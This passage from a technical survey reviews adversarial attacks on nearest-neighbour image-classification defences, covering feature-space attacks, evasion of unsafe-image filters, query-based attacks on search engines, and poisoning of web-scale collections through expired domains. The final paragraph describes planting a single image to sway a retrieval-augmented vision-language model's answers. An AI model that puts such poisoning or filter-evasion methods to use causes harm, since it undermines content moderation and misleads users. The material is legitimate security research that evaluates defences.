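| Match one image, each pixel changed by at most 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 |
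| Guide images, each pixel changed by at most 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 |
| Match one image, length limited to about 3.5 | 50.0% | 3.44 |
| Guide images, length limited to about 3.5 | 0.6% | 3.38 |

The guide-image attack reduced accuracy to zero with a per-pixel limit of 0.3. Limits of 0.2 and 0.3 are large, since 0.2 is 51 steps on the 255-step scale, but digits are black and white and stay readable under changes that would ruin a photograph. The comparison with the earlier attack is more useful, because it shows that a defence that seemed to withstand an attack built for it lost almost all its accuracy to a better attack under the same limits.

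Attacks also cut the accuracy of plain nearest-neighbour search on pixels from 95.7% to 9.9%. The perturbations had an average length of 6.57, about three times the 2.16 needed to reduce Deep kNN's accuracy to zero when the attack could choose the length.

Deep kNN also gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low when the neighbours disagree more than they do for ordinary images. An operator could reject inputs with low scores. Sitawarin and Wagner tried a cut-off of 0.1, which reduced accuracy on clean digits to 91.2%, but 28% of the adversarial digits made with the 0.2 limit still passed, as did 43% of those made with the 0.3 limit. The attack was not designed to raise the score. A similar filter for the web-scale defence would probably reject many more clean images, because photographs from ImageNet's many similar classes would often be each other's neighbours.

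### A stronger attack, and a small copy of the web-scale defence

The 2019 attack chose its guide images and threshold once and then kept them, as Dubey and colleagues did with the neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, removed this restriction. Their new attack looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer:

$$\min_\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left\{w_i\left(\lVert \tilde x_i - (x+\delta) \rVert_2^2 - \eta^2\right) + \Delta,\; 0\right\} + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

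Half of the guide images $\tilde x_i$ now come from the true class. These have $w_i = -1$, so the attack pushes them outside the threshold and pulls the others, which have $w_i = 1$, inside. The small constant $\Delta$ prevents ties, and $c$ sets how much the length of the perturbation counts. Every few steps (20 in one experiment), the attack updates the threshold and the guide images, since the image may have moved close to other stored images of the true class. It also runs several times from different starting points, including nearby images of other classes, because the search for a perturbation can get stuck when the features come from a neural network.

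When K = 1 and the search compares pixels, a slow method by Yang and colleagues finds the shortest possible adversarial perturbation, which shows how much longer the perturbations from faster attacks are. The researchers used 2,000 stored digits, all 3s and 5s.

| Attack | Average length, K = 1 | Average length, K = 5 | Running time, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, exact | 2.48 | – | – |
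| Yang and colleagues, approximate | 2.48 | 3.25 | 44 hours |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 3.43 | 3.98 | 1 minute |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 2.75 | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

For K = 1, the 2019 attack used perturbations 39% larger than necessary, and the new attack's were 11% larger. Robustness figures that rely on the older attack are therefore probably too high. No exact method is practical for K = 50, so the true figures for the defences are unknown.

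Sitawarin and Wagner also rebuilt the defence of Dubey and colleagues on a small scale. Their version searched the MNIST training set using features from three layers of a small network, compressed to 64 numbers, and averaged 50 neighbours with equal weights. The table gives the average length of the perturbations that changed each system's answer, over the first 100 test digits it classified correctly.

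| System | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt defence, ordinary network | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Rebuilt defence, adversarially trained network | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |
| Deep kNN, ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 1.40 to fool the ordinary network without a search, and 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained one. The rebuilt defence seemed to make the ordinary network considerably more robust under the 2019 attack, but under the 2020 attack it was slightly less robust than the network alone (1.26 against 1.40). That difference may not mean much, because the test used only 100 digits and the attacks differed, but the apparent benefit of the search had disappeared. None of the neighbour-search defences in the study was more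 robust than the adversarially trained network without a search.

This does not settle how the full-size system would fare, because the copy used 60,000 digits instead of a billion photographs and left out the confidence weighting. Sitawarin and Wagner argue that their attack is clearly stronger than the ones used on the ImageNet system, because it updates its guide images and uses a better threshold. But they did not run it on that system, and they say they cannot conclude that the defence will necessarily fail there. Among these studies, only the paper that introduced the web-scale system attacks the system itself.

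### Why a small move can replace the neighbours

How far an attacker has to move a feature vector depends on how crowded its surroundings are. Local intrinsic dimension measures this crowding from the distances to successive neighbours, and Pope and colleagues have estimated it for ImageNet photographs. Amsaleg and colleagues proved in 2017, under certain assumptions, that a higher local intrinsic dimension reduces the change needed to turn a point's K-th neighbour into its first. According to Sitawarin and Wagner's summary of the result, the required change tends to zero as the dimension tends to infinity.

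A rough calculation shows why. Let the nearest stored image be at distance $r_1$ from the query and the k-th nearest at distance $r_k$, in directions at right angles to each other, as is typical in high dimensions. If the query moves a distance $t$ towards the k-th neighbour, its distance to that neighbour becomes $r_k - t$, and its distance to the original nearest becomes $\sqrt{r_1^2 + t^2}$. The two are equal when

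$$t = \frac{r_k^2 - r_1^2}{2 r_k}$$

If images are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, $r_k/r_1$ is about $k^{1/d}$. The required move, as a share of the distance to the k-th neighbour, is therefore

$$\frac{t}{r_k} \approx \frac{1 - k^{-2/d}}{2}$$

| Local intrinsic dimension | Move that makes the 50th neighbour the nearest | Move that makes the millionth neighbour the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% of the way | 47% of the way |
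| 20 | 16% | 37% |
| 40 | 9% | 25% |
| 100 | 4% | 12% |

In 40 dimensions, moving an image a quarter of the way to its millionth neighbour is enough to make that neighbour the nearest. A collection of 1 billion images has about a million per class, so photographs of another class might start to appear at around that rank. But real photographs are not evenly spread, and an attacker would have to move the image further if classes form separate clusters. The attacker also needs many neighbours from the wrong class. However, images of one class tend to lie in similar directions, so moving towards one often brings others closer.

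Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, point out that in a large collection, a tiny change to the query can swap the order of two stored images that are almost equally far from it, so an ordinary feature space cannot guarantee a stable neighbour list. The swap alone does little harm to a classifier if both images have the same label. Their alternative retrains a network for every query, which would take a lot of computation for a service that handles many uploads. They tested it against noise on small datasets, not against attacks.

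Intrinsic dimension explains only part of an image classifier's vulnerability. Amsaleg and colleagues changed the vectors directly, whereas someone attacking a photograph has to change pixels and rely on the network to turn those changes into a large move in feature space. Sitawarin and Wagner measured both intrinsic dimension and the network's sensitivity on MNIST, defining sensitivity as the largest factor by which the network can magnify a tiny change to the image.

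| What the search compares | Local intrinsic dimension | Stretching factor | Average perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 12.9 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Features of an ordinary classifier | 8.5 | 26.2 | 2.11 |
| Features trained to separate the classes more sharply | 7.0 | 37.8 | 1.71 |
| Features of an autoencoder | 14.5 | 1.5 | 3.07 |
| Features of an adversarially trained classifier | 6.5 | 1.8 | 3.04 |

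The autoencoder had the highest intrinsic dimension and was still among the most robust, because it barely stretched small changes. The features trained to separate the classes more sharply had a low dimension but were the least robust of the five. The stretching factor is an imperfect measure, since multiplying every feature by ten would raise it tenfold without changing any neighbours. The perturbation lengths come from the 2019 attack and are probably too high. Even so, the pattern suggests that reducing a network's sensitivity helps the defence more than reducing the dimension of its features. Dubey and colleagues measured neither quantity for the ResNet-50 features their system searches.

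### Making a search return another picture's results

Attacks on image search engines show how far an attacker can move a feature vector. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, wanted to let people search with a picture without revealing it. Their attack starts from a harmless carrier image, such as a flower, and changes it until its feature vector matches that of a hidden target image, such as a tower. With vectors scaled to length one, it minimises

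$$1 - h(x)^\top h(x_t) + \lambda \lVert x - x_c \rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ gives the feature vector, $x_t$ is the target and $x_c$ the carrier. The first part is zero when the two vectors are identical. The weight $\lambda$ controls how closely the result must resemble the carrier.

Once the vectors match, any search that relies on them returns the same results for the flower as for the tower, whatever images the collection contains. The attacker therefore does not need to know any of the stored images. PGD-FS, by contrast, starts from a list of neighbours.

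The researchers measured search quality by mean average precision, which is 100 if the search always ranks every relevant picture ahead of the rest. Searching a set of photographs of Paris landmarks with the real target pictures scored 41.3. Searching with altered pictures of flowers scored the same when the attacker knew the whole system, an AlexNet with one particular way of combining its outputs into a vector. The attack took about two seconds per picture on a GPU.

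The attack also worked when the attacker knew the network but not the later steps. A search using R-MAC, which produced the features for the 50 billion All images, scored 44.1 with the real targets as queries and 42.9 with flowers computed for a different method. When the system also applied principal component analysis with rescaling, which the attack did not account for, the flowers scored only 0.2 points below the real targets at full resolution and 5.1 points below when the system shrank the pictures first. The steps that turn a network's output into a short vector therefore add little protection by themselves.

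These perturbations were often larger than those used to test the web-scale defence. Tolias and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and reported the average change to the carrier. The last column gives this change as a relative perturbation size, assuming that the reported change is a mean square per pixel value and that the image has a root-mean-square value of 0.5.

| Weight λ | Similarity of the feature vector to the target's (1 = identical) | Mean squared change per pixel value | Approximate relative size |
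|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0177 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.0083 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.0008 | 0.06 |

At a relative size of about 0.06, the flower's features were still some distance from the target's, so the search might return a mixture of results. The paper does not give the search quality for this setting. However, attacking a classifier is easier than hiding a tower, because any 50 photographs of a wrong class will do, and a similar class such as "vase" may be much closer to a teapot than a tower is to a flower. This version of the attack also had to work at several image resolutions at once, which probably required larger changes.

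The attack's success depended most on knowing the network. When Tolias and colleagues computed flowers on both AlexNet and ResNet-18 and used them on VGG16, which had played no part in the attack, the score on the Paris pictures fell from 54.0 to 6.6. On the other three test sets, it fell by 35 to 73 points. They conclude that attacks on search features transfer to unseen networks much less well than attacks on classifiers. This supports the advice of Dubey and colleagues to make the search network unlike the classifier, at least while the attacker does not know which network it is.

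### Making the features robust

An obvious defence against attacks that move an ordinary network's features is to use a network whose features move less. Sitawarin and Wagner tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a search with K = 75 to a small ResNet, with and without adversarial training. The relative sizes again assume a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5.

| System | Clean accuracy | Average perturbation needed | Approximate relative size |
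|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.0% | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary network with search | 93.0% | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Adversarially trained network | 80.5% | 1.24 | 0.045 |
| Adversarially trained network with search | 79.5% | 2.30 | 0.083 |

The search made the system easier to fool when it used ordinary features, but with robust features it nearly doubled the perturbation needed and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. Adversarial training had already reduced accuracy by 12.5 points, more than the 8 points that the web-scale defence loses on ImageNet.

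The figure of 2.30 on CIFAR-10 comes from the 2019 attack, so it is probably too high. On MNIST, the 2020 attack reduced the figures for searches on adversarially trained features by 8% to 22%. A 22% reduction on CIFAR-10 would leave about 1.8, still above the 1.24 of the network without a search. But a search had also appeared to help adversarially trained networks on MNIST, until the 2020 attack reversed that result. The 2020 paper does not repeat the CIFAR-10 test.

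A defender can also prove that a perturbation cannot change the nearest neighbour's class. Sitawarin and Wagner trained a network that never increases distances, so a perturbation of length $\delta$ moves the feature vector by at most $\delta$. Suppose the nearest stored image of the right class is at distance 2 in feature space and the nearest of any wrong class is at 5. The perturbation can increase the first distance to at most $2 + \delta$ and reduce the second to no less than $5 - \delta$, so the answer cannot change as long as $\delta$ is below 1.5, half the gap between the two distances.

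On MNIST, this method classified 97.0% of clean digits correctly. It guaranteed the answer for 80% of test digits against any perturbation shorter than 0.5, and for 36% against any shorter than 1. The guarantee covers only K = 1, and the researchers say it needs better networks to work on larger datasets.

For photographs, the most encouraging results come from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. The researchers started from CLIP and used a training method called FARE, which first finds the perturbation that moves an image's feature vector furthest from the original network's vector for the clean image:

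$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \rVert_2^2$$

Training then adjusts the new network $\phi$ to reduce this distance, without using labels. The network learns to give a perturbed image nearly the same vector that the original network gave the clean one. The training images came from ImageNet, with changes of up to $\epsilon = 4/255$ per pixel value.

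Adversarial training also made the features better at judging similarity on clean images. On a test in which people had chosen which of two pictures looked more like a third, the ordinary CLIP network matched their choice 87.2% of the time and the adversarially trained one 90.6%. When an attacker changed the third picture by up to 4/255 per pixel value, agreement fell to 0.0% for the ordinary network and 74.3% for the trained one. Neither more attack steps nor an attack that uses no gradients reduced such figures significantly, so the trained network's robustness is unlikely to come from blocked gradients.

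The researchers also tested the case that Dubey and colleagues had in mind, an objectionable picture that someone wants to pass off as harmless. The collection held 500 safe pictures, 500 pornographic ones and 500 in a buffer class between the two. Each new picture received the label of the most similar stored picture. The attacker knew the feature network but not the stored pictures. Over 200 steps, the attack changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 to move the new picture's features towards those of 16 other pictures of the desired class.

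| Feature network | Unsafe pictures recognised, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe pictures recognised, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

With ordinary CLIP features, 89.0% of the attacked unsafe pictures passed as safe, compared with 18.6% for the adversarially trained version, whose other errors fell into the buffer class. Accuracy on unattacked images was nearly the same for both. A change of 8/255 per pixel value is roughly the size used in the main tests of the web-scale defence and twice the limit used in training.

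The attacker in the 75.0% result did not have full knowledge of the defence. An attacker who had the stored pictures could find the safe one with the most similar features and aim only for that one, since a single neighbour decides the label. Such knowledge made a difference in a related test of the detector used to filter LAION-5B, a large public set of images and captions. The detector, a small classifier on top of CLIP features, recognised 99.6% of clean unsafe pictures. It recognised 28.2% of attacked ones when the attacker knew only the CLIP network, and none when the attacker also knew the small classifier.

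Telling three broad categories apart is also much easier than telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart. The same paper reports that its robust CLIP networks lost accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. A web-scale search with these features might therefore resist attacks better but recognise fewer ordinary photographs. None of these studies has measured that trade-off with a collection of a billion images.

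## Attackers who know only part of the collection

PGD-FS pushes a photograph's features away from those of its nearest neighbours, so an attacker without the defender's collection must find neighbours among other images. Dubey and colleagues consider this the likely case in practice and tested it in two experiments. Their attacker has the classifier and the feature network, and lacks only some or all of the stored images.

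### Two experiments with 500 million images

In both experiments, the defence searches 500 million Targeted images. In the first, the attacker holds a random part of those images, and accuracy under PGD-FS falls as that part grows. In the second, the attacker always holds 500 million images, and the researchers vary how many of them are also in the defence's collection. Accuracy falls rapidly as the overlap grows, though Dubey and colleagues describe the defence as effective while the overlap is limited. They show both results in charts, without giving the exact accuracies.

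The first experiment cannot separate the effect of the attacker's collection size from the effect of its overlap with the defence's collection, because every image the attacker gains is one that the defence also stores. If the attacker holds a random fraction $f$ of the defence's images, they have on average $50f$ of the 50 images that vote, and their own 50 nearest images come from about the $50/f$ nearest images in the defence's collection. The last column below assumes images spread evenly in 40 dimensions.

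| Share of the defence's images held | Images held | Voting images the attacker has | Places in the defence's ranking that the attacker's list covers | Extra distance to the attacker's fiftieth neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 0.5 | 5,000 | 12% |
| 10% | 50 million | 5 | 500 | 6% |
| 50% | 250 million | 25 | 100 | 2% |
| 100% | 500 million | 50 | 50 | 0% |

In the second experiment, an attacker with 10% overlap also has about 5 of the 50 voting images. The other 45 on the attacker's list are as close to the photograph as the defence's own neighbours, but the defence does not count them in its vote. Dubey and colleagues do not compare the two charts at the same share, which would show whether the attack needs the voting images themselves or only images that are equally close.

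### Why a sample can stand in for the whole

Even 1% of the collection is 5 million photographs, or about 5,000 per ImageNet class. A sample of that size shows roughly where classes such as teapots and vases lie in feature space, whichever photographs it contains. The neighbours an attacker finds in it are only slightly farther away than those in the full collection, so they should point the attack in a similar direction.

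Experiments with other classifiers support this. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split 50,000 handwritten digits into five sets with no images in common and trained a separate model on each. Perturbations computed on one neural network fooled the others at least 49% of the time. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the rate was above 94%. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reports that neural networks and support vector machines, another type of classifier, are often vulnerable to similar perturbations when trained on different parts of the data.

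Papernot and colleagues found that perturbations transferred less well between nearest-neighbour classifiers than between other types of classifier. They suggest that this could simply be because nearest-neighbour classifiers have no gradient. The web-scale defence should be easier to attack with a substitute collection, because its attacker has the exact feature network and can compute gradients through it.

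Overlap may matter separately from size because PGD-FS acts on individual images. Suppose the photograph's 50 neighbours all lie at distance $r$ from it, in unrelated directions. Their average is then only about $r/\sqrt{50}$, or $0.14r$, from the photograph, but each of the 50 contributes to it. If the attack moves the photograph a distance $t$ directly away from this average, the squared distance to each of the 50 grows on average by

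$$t^2 + 0.28\,r\,t$$

while the squared distance to other nearby images grows by only about $t^2$. With $t = r/2$, the 50 end up behind images that were originally up to 7% farther away. In 40 dimensions, there are about 700 images within that distance, and they would take over the vote.

An attacker with the defence's own images therefore moves the adversarial image away from the neighbours that vote on its class. An attacker with a separate sample moves it away from images that have no vote, and most of the images that do vote remain among its nearest neighbours. Real photographs of one class often lie in similar directions, which would make overlap less important than in this calculation, but the rapid fall in accuracy suggests that PGD-FS still depends heavily on the exact list.

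Knowing only part of the collection probably matters less to an attacker who chooses a wrong class and moves the photograph towards it. In the test on unsafe pictures described earlier, such an attack defeated a search on ordinary CLIP features even though the attacker had none of the stored images. Nobody has reported the same test on the web-scale defence. Sitawarin and Wagner gave their attacker the whole training set, so their experiments do not show how much less effective their stronger attack would be with only part of it.

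### Secrecy as a defence

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the search can withstand attackers who know about it if the defender uses some kind of "data obfuscation", which means keeping the exact images from them. They accept that this gives no security against an attacker with full knowledge. But they argue that, in practice, outsiders will find it difficult to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images, and that the defender can choose the images at random.

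Security researchers usually distrust defences that depend on secrecy. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to adversarial images. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, but say that the defender should generally be able to replace it easily after a leak, and that attackers should generally not be able to extract it by querying the system.

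Random numbers that the system generates anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and they call resistance to such attackers a bare minimum. The main tables of the 2019 paper cover only attackers of this kind.

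Dubey and colleagues published the design of the web-scale defence, which relies on the secrecy of its stored images much as encryption relies on the secrecy of a key. The images work less well than a key because a partial copy is useful to an attacker. Half of an encryption key does not decrypt half of a message, but an attacker with half of the images already has about 25 of the 50 neighbours that vote on an image's class.

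### A fixed collection and a changing one

A fixed secret collection protects the defence only until someone copies it or assembles a similar one. It also gives attackers unlimited time, because a perturbed photograph that gets the wrong label once will get it every time.

An operator can instead redraw the collection regularly. At the rate of 1,000 images per second assumed earlier, one GPU would process 500 million new images in about six days. If the operator has already processed a larger pool, redrawing only requires a new index. Finding enough images is harder. The Targeted collection of 1 billion probably contained nearly all the site's images with suitable hashtags. If the operator drew a random half of it each month, an attacker who had obtained last month's half would already have about half of this month's images.

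Drawing 500 million images at random from the 50 billion All images would reduce the expected overlap to 1%, but would lower accuracy somewhat, because random images work slightly less well than Targeted ones.

Redrawing the collection makes a leaked list out of date and may spoil perturbations tuned against the previous collection, but it does not hide what kind of images the operator uses. If the attacker has the whole pool of 1 billion images, the 100 nearest in it include nearly all the 50 that vote, whichever random half of the pool the operator draws. The attacker doesn't know which of the 100 will vote, but can try to replace them all with images of a wrong class.

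This uncertainty does make the attack harder. Sitawarin and Wagner measured how much larger a perturbation must be to fool Deep kNN, the defence that searches at every layer, by a wide margin. On handwritten digits, changing the answer took an average perturbation of 1.75. Making about 98% of the neighbours belong to the wrong class took 3.39, and making all of them do so took 4.03, which is clearly visible to people.

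An attacker would often succeed with a smaller margin. Suppose the system finds the 500 nearest images and picks 50 of them at random for each query. If 60% of the 500 belong to one wrong class, that class wins a majority of the 50 votes about nine times in ten. This random choice meets the test for a legitimate secret, but it helped Zhao and Cho's retrieval-augmented network only slightly under a direct attack on ImageNet.

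Some other defences use a real key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a system that transforms each image with a secret key before classifying it. The operator can replace the key by retraining the model. In *Sitatapatra* (2019), the key changes the network itself. An attacker who can observe the inputs and outputs of one such network can build adversarial images for it, but those images don't work on a network with a different key.

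Services that each searched a separate image collection might get a similar benefit, because a photograph tuned against one might fail on the others. The overlap experiment makes this plausible, but it tested only one attack. The services would still be vulnerable to attacks that move the photograph towards a wrong class.

### Whether the images are hard to obtain

The largest public collection that Dubey and colleagues used in 2019 had 100 million images. Much larger ones appeared soon afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes of several collections that pair web images with text.

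| Public collection | Year | Images | Size relative to 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 4.6 times |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 million | 4.5 times |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 million | 2.5 times |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.5 times |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.8 times |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.02 times |

The three largest are parts of LAION-5B and together contain 5.9 billion images, almost 12 times as many as the defence used in the overlap experiment. Hundreds of millions of images are therefore no longer difficult to obtain, although an attacker needs the storage and time to download them.

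Obtaining the same images may be harder. The Targeted images came from a social media site, and their overlap with LAION is unknown. An operator without such a private archive would probably build the defence from a public collection, and an attacker's copy could then overlap with it almost completely.

Public collections are lists of links, so two people who download one at different times do not get identical copies. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million images in LAION-400M, or about 45%, had changed between November 2021 and August 2022. Their test for change was strict, so some of these images may differ only in file size. A resized photograph has nearly the same feature vector as the original and would still be useful to the attacker.

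An attacker who wants to disguise one photograph also needs far fewer than 500 million images. If the collection has about 500,000 images per class, the true class and one wrong class together have about a million, or 0.2% of the total. Only the images near the photograph matter, and a keyword search would supply many images of both classes.

### Attacks through repeated queries

An attacker may not need any copy of the collection. Visual search engines show users the images they find, so one query with the photograph reveals its nearest neighbours, which are the images PGD-FS needs.

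Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, attack such search engines without knowing the network or the stored images. They want the perturbed picture to return none of the $K$ images that the original returned. To measure progress, they give the image at place $i$ in a list a weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(2^{K-k}-1\right)}$$

Each original result still in the new list adds its old weight times its new one to the score. With $K = 3$, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An unchanged list scores 0.625, a reversed one 0.063, and a list of entirely new images 0.

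The attacker can use the score in place of a gradient. The attacker changes the picture slightly in some direction, queries the engine again and checks whether the score has changed. Random directions waste many queries, so the attack takes its directions from a substitute network.

An attacker can train the substitute on the search engine's results. Li and colleagues start with an arbitrary picture, pick ten of the results as new queries, and repeat this until they have made 1,111 queries. The engine ranks results by similarity, and the substitute learns to reproduce that ranking. With 1,000 results per query, the procedure also collects up to 1.1 million stored images. Copying a collection of 500 million images this way would take at least 500,000 queries, and probably many more because results repeat.

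On Bing Visual Search, the attack succeeded for 98% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an average of 33 queries. The substitute model was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a picture with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, this allows a relative perturbation size of up to 0.2, more than three times the size in the main tables for the web-scale defence.

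Success here meant that none of the original top 100 results remained. A photograph of a teapot that returned 100 different teapots would count as a success, but the defence would still label it correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail in practice when the collection has many relevant images, and show an example from Bing. Their laboratory tests, with a limit of 0.05 per pixel value and $K = 16$, fit this pattern:

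| Test collection | Average images per class | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59 | 69% | 93 |
| Online products | 5 | 90% | 35 |
| Clothes | 7 | 92% | 35 |

The web-scale collections have hundreds of thousands of images for a typical class, so the 98% from Bing probably overstates how easily this attack would change a label. Li and colleagues warn that some of their adversarial pictures may stop working after a few days because Bing updates its engine often. This gives some support to redrawing the collection.

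The defence can also hide its neighbours and return only a label, which gives the attacker much less information. But attacks on services that return labels have needed few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes a test on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels for each picture. The researchers used 20 other networks to compute perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 12 out of 255. They changed the top label for 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. Any change of the top label counted as a success, even to another correct description of the same object.

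Papernot and colleagues trained substitute models that agreed with a nearest-neighbour classifier's labels more than 80% of the time, so an attacker can imitate such a classifier without its stored images. They tested this on handwritten digits, and a classifier that uses a collection of web photographs would be harder to imitate.

None of these query attacks has targeted the web-scale defence. In the published tests of the defence, the attacker gets one attempt per photograph and no feedback. An attacker who can resubmit a picture could try several perturbations and keep the first that gets a wrong label, so accuracy against such an attacker would be lower than the figures in the main tables.

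### Planting images in the collection

An attacker can also add images to the collection by putting them where the operator will gather them. Carlini and colleagues showed how to do this with public collections that consist of links. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. The researchers bought a few domains to measure how often people download the collections, but served no altered images. They searched for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

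They tested attacks on training. They replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a CLIP-style network on the altered collection. The network gave one chosen image the wrong label in 60% of the trials. In a second test, they made a filter for unsafe images flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time. In these attacks, the attacker cannot change the text that accompanies each image.

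The search defence needs no training and ignores the accompanying text, so an attacker could defeat it by planting far fewer than 1,000 images. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph until the classifier mislabels it, then gets 50 almost identical versions into a collection of 500 million images (0.00001% of the total). When the attacker submits the perturbed photograph, the search returns those 50 versions, because no other image is as close. The predictions stored for them are wrong in the same way, so the system gives the same answer as a ResNet-50 with no defence.

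This follows from how the defence works, but Dubey and colleagues did not test it. A filter that removes near-duplicates would stop the simplest version of the attack, so an attacker would have to vary the images more while keeping their features close together.

Planted images affect a collection only if the operator builds or updates it after the attacker posts them. The operator may redraw the collection to keep it secret, but each update that includes recent images gives the attacker another chance to plant some. To get images into the Targeted collection, an attacker need only add a suitable hashtag. If the operator draws 1% of a larger pool at random, the attacker has to post about 5,000 images to get 50 into the collection.

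Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers of link collections include a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, for every image. A downloader can then reject any file that differs from the one the publisher saw. The check also rejects harmless changes, so in August 2022 it would have excluded at least the 183 million altered images in LAION-400M. It does not help if the publisher's own copy contains planted images. For collections that take regular snapshots of a website, the researchers suggest collecting pages in a random order, or waiting until moderators have had time to remove malicious changes.

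*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) extends planting to systems that answer questions by retrieving pictures of documents and passing them to a language model that can read images. One of its attacks adds a single image meant to be retrieved for any question and to influence the answer. The paper also considers attackers who do not know the target models and compute the image using substitute models. A single planted image would have little effect on an equally weighted vote among 50 neighbours, though it could count for more under CBW-D.
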